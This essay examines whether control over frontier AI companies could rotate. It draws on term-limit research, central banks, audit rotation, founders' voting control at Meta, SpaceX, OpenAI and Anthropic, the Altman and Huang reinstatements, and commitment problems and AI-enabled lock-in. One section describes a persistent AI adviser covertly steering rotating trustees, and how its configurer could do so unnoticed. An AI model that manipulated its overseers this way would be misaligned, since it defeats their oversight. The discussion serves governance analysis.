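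Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 for *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*. Term limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won office, but they changed how legislators described their work, making them less attached to their own districts and more attentive to other concerns. The limits also weakened committee chairs and majority party leaders, and gave governors and civil servants more power over legislation.

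Niemi and Rulison's review of the research, *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2011), reported that term-limited legislators knew less about policy and procedure. Many had to learn very quickly. In Michigan, 60% of lower house members were new in 1998.

Surveys record impressions, but *Adapting to Term Limits* (Cain and Kousser, 2004) examined what California's legislators did. In 1990 voters had limited them to six years in the Assembly, the lower house, and eight in the Senate, with a lifetime ban on returning to the same house. Cain and Kousser compared governors' budget proposals with the final budgets, line by line, for health care, higher education and business services. They chose two pairs of years with similar party control and economic conditions. The amount legislators changed fell from 19.5% of final spending to 8.4% in one pair, and from 14.4% to 6.8% in the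 other.

*Legislatures Under Stress* (Kousser, 2025), slides for a legislators' training course, gives similar figures for six states. Its figures for California differ slightly from those in the earlier report.

| State | Term limits? | Change to governor's request, earlier budgets | Change to governor's request, later budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | 16.2% | 6.7% |
| Colorado | Yes | 10.3% | 2.1% |
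| Maine | Yes | 26.5% | 19.2% |
| Oregon | Yes | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Illinois | No | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| New Mexico | No | 2.1% | 5.1% |

Legislators lost influence over the budget in all four states with term limits and gained some in both states without them. But six states is a small sample, and legislators in the two states without limits started with so little influence that they could hardly have lost much. In California, the whole decline came from health care, where the share of the budget that legislators changed fell from 31.8% to 8.7% in one pair of years and from 21.2% to 3.7% in the other. The share rose in higher education and business services. Health budgets are complicated, so inexperience may well have mattered most there, but something else about health spending could explain the result.

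California's law also cut the legislature's budget. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives members expert advice on spending, shrank from 98 staff to 43 between 1990 and 1992 (Robinson 2011, *Shifting Power in Sacramento*). The state lost many of its expert advisers shortly before it lost its experienced politicians, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate.

Some things didn't get worse under term limits. Assembly members first elected in 1996 got slightly more than half their bills through both houses, about the same as those first elected in 1986. Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that term-limited legislatures passed better or worse laws. These findings are less reassuring for AI, because the average quality of many laws is a poor guide to the chance of one irreversible mistake.

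Part of what looks like lost expertise may be lost motivation. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) followed roughly 6,000 legislators in states with term limits, using records of about 780,000 bills. Legislators who could no longer seek re-election sponsored fewer bills, did less in committee and missed more votes. They were at their most experienced, so ignorance can't have caused the decline, and training wouldn't have prevented it.

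The length of the limit also matters a great deal. Citizens Research Council's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* attributed that state's troubles mainly to its having the shortest and strictest limits in the country. California relaxed its rules in 2012 to let new members serve twelve years in a single house. Turnover in the Assembly fell from 50% in 2012 to 8% in 2018, according to PPIC's *New Term Limits Add Stability to the State Legislature* (2018), and members' average experience rose to almost five years. But senators averaged only 6.5 years of experience after the 2018 election, compared with 18 years in 1995, before the original limits had forced any of them out.

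### Who gained from the newcomers' inexperience

Governors and civil servants gained the most, partly because they knew more and partly because they had time to wait. "The bureaucracies know that they can wait us out", a California Senate committee chair told Cain and Kousser. Legislators there made about 199 requests a year for information from government agencies through one formal budget report before the limits took effect, and about 121 a year afterward.

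A former Assembly employee compared the legislature to a board of directors that "doesn't know anything about the company". The comparison could apply directly to a rotating board at a frontier developer. Researchers who know that the trustees will leave in two years can delay an unwelcome instruction until then.

Legislative staff are a more complicated case. Robinson interviewed 18 senior staff members in California and concluded that term limits had made staff "potentially more powerful, but less competent". One Assembly adviser, asked why he had never run for office, said he already wrote most of the bills that came through his office. This evidence is limited, because people tend to overrate their own importance and 16 of the 18 worked for the Assembly.

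The two houses had treated their staff differently. Between 1989 and 2000, the average tenure of the Assembly's chief committee advisers fell from 8.7 years to 4. In the Senate it rose from 5.3 years in 1990 to 7.8 in 2000. Senate leaders told new chairs to keep their committee's staff for at least six months, and the least experienced chairs got the most experienced advisers. This preserved knowledge but made new chairs depend on advisers somebody else had chosen.

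The evidence is mixed on whether term limits let lobbyists take over, as critics often predict. In Michigan, according to the Citizens Research Council, interest groups replaced local officials as a main source of information and guidance for legislators. But newcomers tend to distrust lobbyists, and turnover breaks up old friendships between lobbyists and legislators.

*K Street on main* (Strickland and Crosson, 2022) studied lobbying in every state over 28 years. It measured how many pairs of clients shared a lobbyist, because lobbyists with long client lists usually attract business by advertising the politicians they know. States with higher turnover had less of this kind of lobbying, and so did states with term limits. The result is a correlation, but it suggests rotation makes personal connections less valuable even while it makes information more valuable.

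If the same happened at an AI company, a supplier or investor would gain less from befriending a trustee, and the people who write the trustees' technical briefings would gain influence. If this inference is right, rotating boards should worry at least as much about who informs them as about who lobbies them.

### Skilled posts that already rotate

Central bankers are a closer match than legislators for AI trustees chosen for their expertise, because legislators can arrive with no relevant training. Each of the seven governors of the US Federal Reserve has a 14-year term, and one term ends every two years. Nobody who has served a full term can be reappointed. The European Central Bank's six executive board members serve eight years and can't be reappointed either. These terms are long enough to learn the job and, in most cases, to outlast the politicians who made the appointment.

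The Federal Reserve also rotates votes among people who keep their jobs. The president of its New York bank always votes on interest rates, while the presidents of the other eleven regional banks take turns holding four votes, usually for a year at a time. All twelve attend the meetings and join the discussion, so those who gain a vote are already familiar with the issues.

Unplanned turnover is different from planned rotation. In 1992, the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that developing countries that often replaced their central bank governors tended to have high inflation. Argentina averaged nearly one governor a year between 1950 and 1989. Some governors may have lost their jobs because of inflation, but a governor whom politicians can dismiss at any time also has a reason to print money when they ask. A fixed term gives the governor some protection from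 that pressure.

Auditors rotate so that they don't become too friendly with the companies they check. Since 2002, US law has made the partner who leads the audit of a listed company step aside after five years. The audit firm can stay, along with its records and most of its team.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether rotating audit partners improves audits. In Australia, Peter Carey and Roger Simnett (2006) found that partners who had been with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. A 2008 study of Taiwanese companies by Chih-Ying Chen, Chan-Jane Lin and Yu-Chen Lin found signs that the quality of reported earnings improved with a partner's tenure. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) studied a large number of US audits and found no decline in quality as partners stayed and little benefit when a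 new one arrived. Rotation seems to do little harm when the organisation around the partner stays in place, but its benefits are uncertain.

The evidence on chief executives is more favourable to turnover, at least in fast-moving industries. Andrew Henderson, Danny Miller and Donald Hambrick (2006) compared 98 chief executives in the food industry with 228 in the computer industry. Food companies performed better the longer their chief executive stayed, and performance declined only under the few who lasted more than ten to fifteen years. Computer companies did best when their chief executive was new, and their performance then steadily declined, probably because the executives' ideas went out of date faster than they could learn new ones.

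AI development presumably resembles the computer industry more than the breakfast cereal industry. If so, a ten-year veteran may have less of an advantage over a capable newcomer than Plato's pilot has over the sailors, since the pilot's knowledge of the stars doesn't go out of date. But the study measured companies' commercial performance, and a new chief executive might boost growth by taking risks that an experienced one would refuse.

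### How many members would know the job?

A board can replace members regularly without losing most of its knowledge at once by staggering their terms. Suppose nine trustees serve three-year terms, three leave each year, and a newcomer needs one year to learn the job. At any time, three members are learning the job and six have already learned it. Since five votes make a majority, the six trained members can outvote the newcomers if they agree with each other.

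If all nine are replaced together, none is trained during the first year and all nine are trained during the next two. The average over three years is six, the same as with staggered terms, but staggering avoids a year in which nobody is trained. That matters most if a single bad decision could be irreversible.

More generally, if a board has *S* seats and terms of *T* years, and learning the job takes *L* years, the average number of trained members is

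*S* × (1 − *L* / *T*).

For a nine-seat board, this gives:

| Time needed to learn the job | Three-year terms | Six-year terms | Nine-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 2 years | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 years | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |

Three-year terms work well if people can learn the job in a year, but badly if they need two, because most members would then always be still learning. Nobody knows how long an AI trustee would need. The formula also assumes that people finish learning. If the technology changes so fast that knowledge goes out of date within two years, even long-serving members have to keep learning, and a longer term adds less expertise than the table suggests.

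New members could also spend their first year attending without a vote, rather like the presidents of the regional reserve banks. If twelve people served four years each and three joined every year, the board would have nine voting members, all with at least a year's training. It would have to pay three more salaries and give three more people access to secrets.

### Which roles could rotate?

Directing AI research seems to be the job least suited to frequent rotation. Projects can take years, much of the knowledge comes from failed experiments that nobody wrote up, and a new director might abandon good work before it produced results. The Athenians made a similar exception when they let generals serve repeatedly while rotating most other offices.

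People who approve releases, veto training runs or audit safety reports need less inventiveness and more independence. They have to understand the evidence and be willing to refuse, and a long friendship with the research team may make refusing harder. Their roles therefore look more suitable for rotation.

California's experience complicates this division. Under term limits, legislators remained fairly good at passing bills but got worse at checking the work of others. Assembly committees screened out fewer bills, and legislators asked agencies fewer questions. Effective oversight depends on remembering what an agency promised three years ago and knowing which official to ask, so an inspector who lacks that knowledge gains little from being independent.

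Newcomers can still investigate officials with the right help. In 2000, California's legislature investigated the state's insurance commissioner, Charles Quackenbush. His staff had recommended fines of more than $3 billion for insurers that had mishandled earthquake claims, but he fined only one company $100,000. Insurers had given $11 million to a foundation that paid for television advertisements featuring him. He resigned that July. Some of the legislators who led the inquiry were new, but others had long experience, and the Assembly had hired a lawyer who used to investigate white-collar crime for federal prosecutors. Cain and Kousser doubted that this success would be easy to repeat after the veterans left.

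Rotating overseers of AI would likewise need experts who worked for them, not the developer, and the power to order their own tests. Otherwise a permanent research director could decide what to measure and which results to present, and the board would vote on a choice the director had largely made.

### AI advisers and the people who configure them

AI could help newcomers learn the job faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied just over 5,000 customer-support workers, about 1,600 of whom received an early AI assistant. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it, while the most experienced workers gained little. If an AI adviser cut a trustee's learning time by the same proportion, from a year to four months, the nine-member board with three-year terms would average eight trained members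 instead of six.

That comparison is generous, because the assistant had learned from a huge number of past customer conversations, and there have been very few decisions about releasing frontier models. But today's AI systems are far more capable than that assistant. A current system could explain a safety test in plain language, look for gaps in a developer's report and find out why an earlier board had refused a similar request. It could also retain detailed knowledge that would otherwise be lost when trustees leave.

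Robinson compares California's legislative staff to the British comedy *Yes, Minister*, in which Sir Humphrey Appleby, a senior civil servant, manipulates a minister who knows less than he does and will soon move on. An AI adviser that stays while trustees come and go would be in much the same position. It could cause the same problem even if it had no ambitions of its own, because whoever writes its instructions, chooses which documents it can read and decides when to replace it with a newer model could influence every board, perhaps without any trustee noticing.

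The experiments on AI persuasion suggest this is a serious risk. Covert persuasion had little effect on voters largely because the subject seldom came up, but trustees would ask their adviser directly about the decision they had to make. The risk is greatest if the adviser is the model the board is judging, or comes from the company that wants to release that model.

A board can check an AI adviser in ways it can't check a human one. It can read the adviser's instructions, put the same question to systems from rival developers, and test all of them on past cases where the right answer is known. Rival systems can agree and still be wrong, since they may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. Some trustees also need to know enough to recognise a bad answer, so AI advisers can reduce the need for human expertise but not remove it.

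The board itself would also have to control the adviser's configuration, or give that job to someone outside the developer, with a fixed term and a public record of changes. If trustees left every three years while the same engineer wrote the adviser's instructions for twenty, the engineer could gain more influence than any trustee.

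## Can someone who owns an AI company be rotated out?

In December 2019 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, stopped running its parent company, Alphabet. Sundar Pichai, already Google's chief executive, became chief executive of Alphabet as well. Page and Brin stayed on the board and kept special shares that together carry slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, so they can still replace the directors who employ Pichai. A term limit on the chief executive could hardly have reduced their control more than stepping down voluntarily did.

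### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

If every share in a company has one vote, a person needs more than half the shares to be sure of controlling the board. Founders of technology companies often avoid this with *dual-class stock*. They sell shares with one vote each to the public and keep shares with more votes, usually ten each. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

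Suppose a company's founder owns 10 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors own 90 million shares with one vote each. The founder has 10% of the shares but 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 52.6%. Shareholders normally vote on each board seat separately, so the founder can fill every seat.

If each of the founder's shares carries *k* votes and every other share carries one, the founder has a majority with anything above

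1 / (*k* + 1)

of the shares. With ten votes per share, that is 9.1%. With 1,000 votes per share, it is about 0.1%.

Suppose the company limits its chief executive to six years. When the founder's term ends, the board can appoint a loyal deputy, and the founder can have the deputy dismissed if they stop being loyal. A waiting period before the founder can return doesn't change this, because the founder can still vote as a shareholder. If the limit exists only in the company's own rules, a majority owner can usually repeal it. A limit that binds such an owner has to come from outside the company, or from a promise that the founder can't later undo alone.

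### Who can remove the leaders of the main developers

| Developer | Chief executive | Who decides who sits on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes in 2025 |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Musk, with about 79% of the votes before the company went public in 2026 |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Page and Brin, with just over half the votes at Alphabet |
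| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit whose directors choose their own successors |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A trust for most seats, and mainly the seven co-founders for the rest |

Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes with only about 14% of its shares. The directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then replace them and take his job back. In 2019 a proposal for an independent chairman won roughly two-thirds of the votes that he and other insiders did not control. It failed, and he is still both chairman and chief executive.

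Musk's position at SpaceX is similar, except that he also owns a large part of the company. He had about 42% of the stock before SpaceX merged with xAI and sold shares to the public. According to the Associated Press' *SpaceX's IPO is set to be the biggest ever* (2026), the company planned to raise up to $75 billion in June. To reduce someone with 79% of the votes to half, a company has to issue new votes equal to 58% of the existing ones. A $75 billion sale by a company worth more than a trillion dollars adds far fewer votes than that, so Musk almost certainly still has his majority.

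At Google, rotating Demis Hassabis's job as head of Google DeepMind would leave Pichai, Alphabet's board and the two founders in place above him.

No founder has a majority of the votes at OpenAI. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and can remove them at any time. This power comes from special rights and not from the foundation's stake, which was only about 26% at the time of the reorganisation, slightly less than Microsoft's. But nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

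Anthropic's arrangement gives outsiders the most formal power over a chief executive. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it "elect and remove" directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust now chooses most of the board, so a handful of trustees could in principle install directors who would dismiss Amodei, even if all seven founders objected.

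The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic chose the original five after a search of about a year. Lichtenberg reported that in late October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired it. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October.

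The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from the founders, but nobody outside the trust can replace them if they become too friendly with the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision still applies, the founders would supply most of the votes needed.

The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else shareholders decide. At least four of the seven have to agree on how to use it. If they can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the company's filing. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to let employees break ties on some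 matters through another class of stock.

The Anthropic founders' control hardly depends on their wealth. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together the seven own roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of that. They would then own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the votes.

### Altman's return to OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the chairman, who resigned the same day. Under OpenAI's legal structure at the time, which has since changed, a non-profit board controlled the business and investors had no vote on who ran it. Altman also owned no shares, so on paper he was one of the easiest chief executives in the industry to remove.

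The directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and had rights to use its technology. It offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, so the directors could keep their authority over OpenAI only by losing its workforce. After five days they reinstated Altman as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a review by a law firm.

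Altman's informal power came from employees who wanted him back and a business partner able to hire them all, though neither had a vote. The board strengthened this power by explaining very little, which gave employees no reason to accept its decision. A term limit known years in advance would at least avoid the surprise and the accusation, and would give a successor time to win people's confidence. But if employees still preferred the old leader when the date arrived, a board would face the same threat of employees leaving.

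### Huang's return to Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, had been chief executive for 33 years when he resigned in November 2026. He owned only a few per cent of the shares, each of which carries one vote.

Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* describes how quickly Huang's position changed. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence had linked him to a businesswoman whom some officials suspected of working for China. No public evidence has established that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. On 8 November he admitted to an affair, and the board opened an investigation but expressed confidence in him. Reports of other affairs followed, including one with an executive who reported to him, and on 11 November the board accepted his resignation.

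Huang offered to come back on 17 November. That evening the chairman, Harvey Jones, told analysts that the board did not intend to reinstate him. The directors had already hired a firm to find a permanent successor, according to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026). Six days later they voted unanimously to bring him back.

Between the refusal and the vote, the US government pressed for Huang's return. President Trump had first suggested Tim Cook of Apple for the job, but on 22 November he publicly called for Huang's reinstatement. Administration officials spent that weekend planning how to get him reinstated and gave Nvidia assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Trump then took credit, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia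 board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

Nvidia gave a more orderly account, in which the directors met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead. But it also acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government", which it said had convinced the board that his return posed no security risk. The board reinstated him while independent directors were still investigating what had happened.

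Investors were another source of pressure. Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher after the announcement, adding about $1 trillion to the company's value. Part of the rise may have come from relief that the government was no longer worried, so it doesn't measure how much investors valued Huang's skills. Still, few directors would want to explain to shareholders why they had turned down such a gain.

Huang's return is more troubling for rotation than Altman's because the support came from a head of state. Officials would have to enforce any law limiting the tenure of AI executives, and in Huang's case officials worked to put an executive back. A three-year waiting period would have prevented both returns only if its administrators had been willing to resist pressure from a president, a workforce or a very large fall in the share price.

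### Expiry dates on founders' votes

The gentlest legal tool for removing an owner's control is a sunset, a date on which shares with extra votes become ordinary ones. Twilio, an American software company, went public in 2016 with extra votes for its founders and other early holders that would expire after seven years. They expired in June 2023. Two investment firms then campaigned for changes at the company, and Jeff Lawson, its co-founder and chief executive, stepped down in January 2024, keeping his ordinary shares. The expiry meant that other shareholders could force him out, though it did not require him to leave.

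Research on share prices gives some support for a limit of about that length. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that investors at first valued American dual-class companies more highly, on average, than comparable single-class companies, but that this advantage disappeared six to nine years after the companies went public. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies whose special votes would expire with others whose special votes would last forever. The companies with permanent founder control had significantly lower valuations seven or more years after going public.

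A founder's judgement may be worth protecting while a company is young but become less valuable as the business changes, much as the performance of long-serving computer executives declined. Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg reported, are consistent with the claim about young companies. Among technology companies that went public from 1980 onwards, those with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points.

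None of these studies can rule out that different kinds of company choose different rules. Founders of the most promising businesses can demand more votes, and founders who accept an expiry date on those votes may be better managers. The studies also measure value to shareholders. A cautious founder who delays a dangerous model could reduce that value while benefiting everyone else.

An expiry date removes control that comes from special votes, but not control that comes from owning a very large part of the company. If every Meta share had one vote, Zuckerberg would drop from about 61% of the votes to about 14%. Musk would lose much less control of SpaceX. If he had 42% of the votes and 80% of the other votes were cast, he would need only about one in twenty of the other votes cast to win.

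Much of the power that founders lose would go to investment companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage other people's savings, together control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. They spread control more widely than one founder does, but they have no term limits either.

Founders also set the terms when they sell shares, so few choose an early expiry date for their extra voting rights. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the two main American stock exchanges to require those rights to expire within seven years, but neither exchange did so.

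### Taking the votes and leaving the profits

An owner can lose control without losing money. In a *voting trust*, shareholders hand their votes to trustees but keep their dividends. Howard Hughes, the film producer and aviator, owned 78% of the airline TWA in 1960 and needed loans to pay for jet aircraft. The lenders required him to put his shares in a voting trust for ten years and chose two of the three trustees. The trustees brought in new managers, who sued him. He never regained control, and in 1966 he sold his shares for about $546 million.

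A voting trust could rotate control over an AI company if its trustees served fixed, staggered terms. Someone would first need enough leverage to make the owner accept it. Hughes's lenders had that leverage, and AI developers also need enormous sums. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion. But suppliers and lenders presumably care more about getting paid than about sharing power, and might well prefer a founder they know.

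Governments have leverage through the permissions they grant. The United States makes some foreign owners of defence contractors transfer their voting rights to American citizens it has approved. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) mentions limits on foreign investors' votes and access to information among the tools the US government uses to control private arms makers.

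The closest precedent for rotating an owner out is in Indian banking. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of India, which licenses the country's banks, ruled that nobody could be chief executive of a private bank for more than 15 years. The limit for founders and major shareholders is 12 years, which the central bank may extend to 15. Anyone who reaches the limit must wait at least three years before returning.

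Uday Kotak had led Kotak Mahindra Bank since it received its licence in 2003. He stepped down in September 2023, four months before a term limit required him to, and Ashok Vaswani, a banker from outside the company, took over in January. Kotak kept about a quarter of the shares and became a non-executive director, but under an earlier settlement with the regulator, the founder's side could use only 15% of the votes. The term limit made Kotak give up the chief executive's job, and the cap on votes stopped him from controlling the board through his shares.

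A government could attach both conditions to a licence for frontier developers, though this is an inference from banking. But unlike an Indian bank, which can't take its depositors to another country, an AI company might threaten to move its researchers and model weights. Data centres are much harder to move, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed that the US government can already restrict who uses those models. The threat to move is probably stronger against a small country than against the United States.

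### Buying the owners out

A government that wants to remove an owner permanently can buy their shares. The US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Buying only the ordinary shares of Anthropic's founders would cost about $149 billion at the $88.91 closing price Zinner gave for 20 November.

All the ordinary shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the votes, so a government that bought every one of them would still be in the minority. To gain control, it would also need the founders' special share. That share pays no dividends and has no market price, so a court would have to decide what control of a frontier developer is worth. If the founders agreed to sell, they could set the price themselves.

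Public ownership would move control to officials, some of whom already face elections and term limits. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the AI companies would partly do this. But it would add ownership to the power that officials already have over access to models. Ministers and agency heads might also keep their decisions secret from the people meant to supervise them. Bostrom points out that only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vice-president Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945 and he became president under the normal rules of succession.

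### The owners' case

Owners can object that they broke no rule. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders disclosed their voting rights before the public bought shares, and anyone who disliked the terms could have invested elsewhere. On this view, a law that cancelled those rights would take away something the founders had kept by agreement.

This is a good argument for compensation and notice. It is a weaker argument against ever limiting an owner's control, because a right to a company's profits doesn't have to include a right to run it. Investors often buy non-voting shares, for example. The agreement was also between founders and investors, and many of the people who object to one person's power over AI were never part of it.

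A second concern is that people may invest less in a company if they expect a government to remove its founder as soon as it succeeds. Founder control evidently doesn't deter investors, since Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private sale, with the founders' control written into the terms. But this doesn't show that a term limit would deter them. If a limit is announced in advance, investors can adjust the price they pay, as buyers of Indian bank shares can. A government that imposed one on a successful company without warning would give investors reason to expect more surprises.

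Some founders also say they need control to protect a mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that founder control could shield long-term research from investors who want quicker returns, though it also concentrates decisions about safety and access in a few people.

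Bostrom gives an example of a decision that ordinary investors might not tolerate. A company could believe there was a 40% chance that its AI models were conscious and give up billions of dollars in profit to look after them. This would be much easier to explain to a few investors who had joined because they shared the founders' values than to Wall Street analysts.

Rotating a founder out could make an AI company less careful. If the founder's votes went to shareholders who mostly wanted profit, those shareholders might choose a successor who released models sooner. This danger is real, but keeping the founders in control guards against it only if they keep their current aims. Nobody else can hold them to those aims, and their successors may not share them. A trust with independent funding, its own experts and staggered terms could protect the same purpose without depending on seven particular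 people. It is harder to know whether its members would do the job better.

### Keeping private ownership and widening it

Bostrom's "open global investment" model would leave AI companies in private hands but let individuals, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps with a cap on each country's stake, such as 20%. A company's home government would regulate it and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalise it or impose punitive taxes.

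The proposal has practical advantages. Company law and stock markets already exist, whereas a new international body could take years to set up. Powerful investors would have a reason to defend the company's independence. Foreign governments might feel less need to race against the project if they had a stake and some votes in it. Bostrom intends the model for the period before AI far exceeds human abilities, not as a permanent system of government.

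He also argues that it would be less unequal than a national project, since an American government project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Even if all Americans had an equal stake in a national project, its global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

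That comparison works for profits, but control depends on votes. Suppose a company let anyone buy shares but gave seven founders 50.1% of the votes, and everyone else's votes followed the worldwide distribution of shares, with a score of 0.91. The score for votes would then be

1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) ≈ 0.955,

which is practically the same as for the national project. Bostrom's own example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each, although he says the numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widely spread.

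If votes were spread widely enough, shareholders could replace the directors whenever they lost confidence in them. Wide ownership still wouldn't be rotation, because nobody would have to leave. The richest shareholders would also always have the most influence, and people too poor to invest would depend on governments or charities to buy shares for them.

The model could even make rotation harder to introduce later. Bostrom suggests reassuring investors with treaties against expropriation, data centres spread across several countries and perhaps remote switches that would let groups of foreign governments shut down the data centres if the host government seized the company. A limit on how long anyone could be chief executive might still count as ordinary regulation. But if a government tried to cancel a founder's votes, the founder could call it expropriation and appeal to the same protections.

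## Can the first holder end rotation before the first handover?

Suppose a government gets past all these objections. The founders of the leading AI company have sold their shares or lost their extra votes, and a new holder takes control of its systems for a single four-year term. The holder has publicly promised to leave on a fixed date, and the law requires it. Even so, somebody must be able to remove a holder who refuses to leave.

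Where term limits worked, another body could enforce them. Athenian jurors, the Venetian Council of Ten and the Reserve Bank of India all had powers that the person leaving office could not take away. If control over advanced AI let the first holder become stronger than every such body within four years, there would be no second holder, so the rules for choosing one would not matter.

### Why a promise to leave may not bind

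Economists call this a *commitment problem*. It arises when someone wants to make a promise now but will have a reason to break it later, when nobody can hold them to it. Before taking control, a candidate needs the support of legislators, shareholders or foreign governments, and offers to leave after four years in return. When the four years are up, the candidate already has control and may no longer need anyone's support. People who foresee this have little reason to believe the promise. Even a sincere candidate may later decide that handing over control during a crisis would be irresponsible.

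Let *B* be the value a holder puts on staying, *L* the loss they would suffer if they tried to stay and failed, and *p* the chance that they would fail. A purely self-interested holder tries to stay if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, which is the same as

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the holder would lose three times as much by trying to stay and failing as they would gain by succeeding, leaving is the better choice when the chance of failure is above one in four. If AI reduced that chance to 1%, leaving would be better only if the loss were more than 99 times the gain.

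Some rulers leave when nobody can force them to, as Sulla did. But people want rotation partly as protection against holders with less restraint.

In a 2000 paper, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used the commitment problem to explain why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. An elite could promise to share its wealth when revolution threatened, but nothing would make it keep the promise once the threat had passed. Giving poorer people the vote solved the problem because they could then enforce the bargain themselves.

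Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks what would happen to such bargains if elites no longer needed the public. In the past, riots threatened elites' safety, and strikes stopped the factories that made them rich. Elites also had reason to pay for schools and healthcare because they needed skilled, healthy workers. AI and robots could replace those workers, while surveillance suppressed dissent and almost unlimited virtual entertainment kept people quiet. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and argues that it could happen without a single company monopolising AI.

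The same change could happen inside a company. OpenAI's employees were able to make its board take Altman back because the company could not function without them, and employees could use the same power to force a leader out. If AI systems did most of their work, threatening to resign would do little to bring a leader back or remove one.

### What used to end long rule

Even rulers who refused to leave have eventually lost power. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes four things that ended past regimes and argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove each of them. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

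The most obvious threat to a regime is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime just by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A world government, or something nearly as extensive, would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or to make its members lose faith.

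Rebels can also bring a regime down from inside, often because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. If AI systems that shared the ruler's goals did those jobs, no essential supporter could switch sides, and rebels would have no hope of defeating a regime far stronger than the population.

New technology can change what people believe and who has power. The printing press, for example, helped to spread Protestantism. New technology would stop causing such changes once people had invented everything important. It might stop mattering long before then if one group was so far ahead that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

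Finally, rulers die, and their successors may have other ideas. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Medicine might one day prevent ageing, and an AI system wouldn't age. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, most dictators lose power before old age would remove them, so a longer life would help a holder of control over AI much less than a loyal army would.

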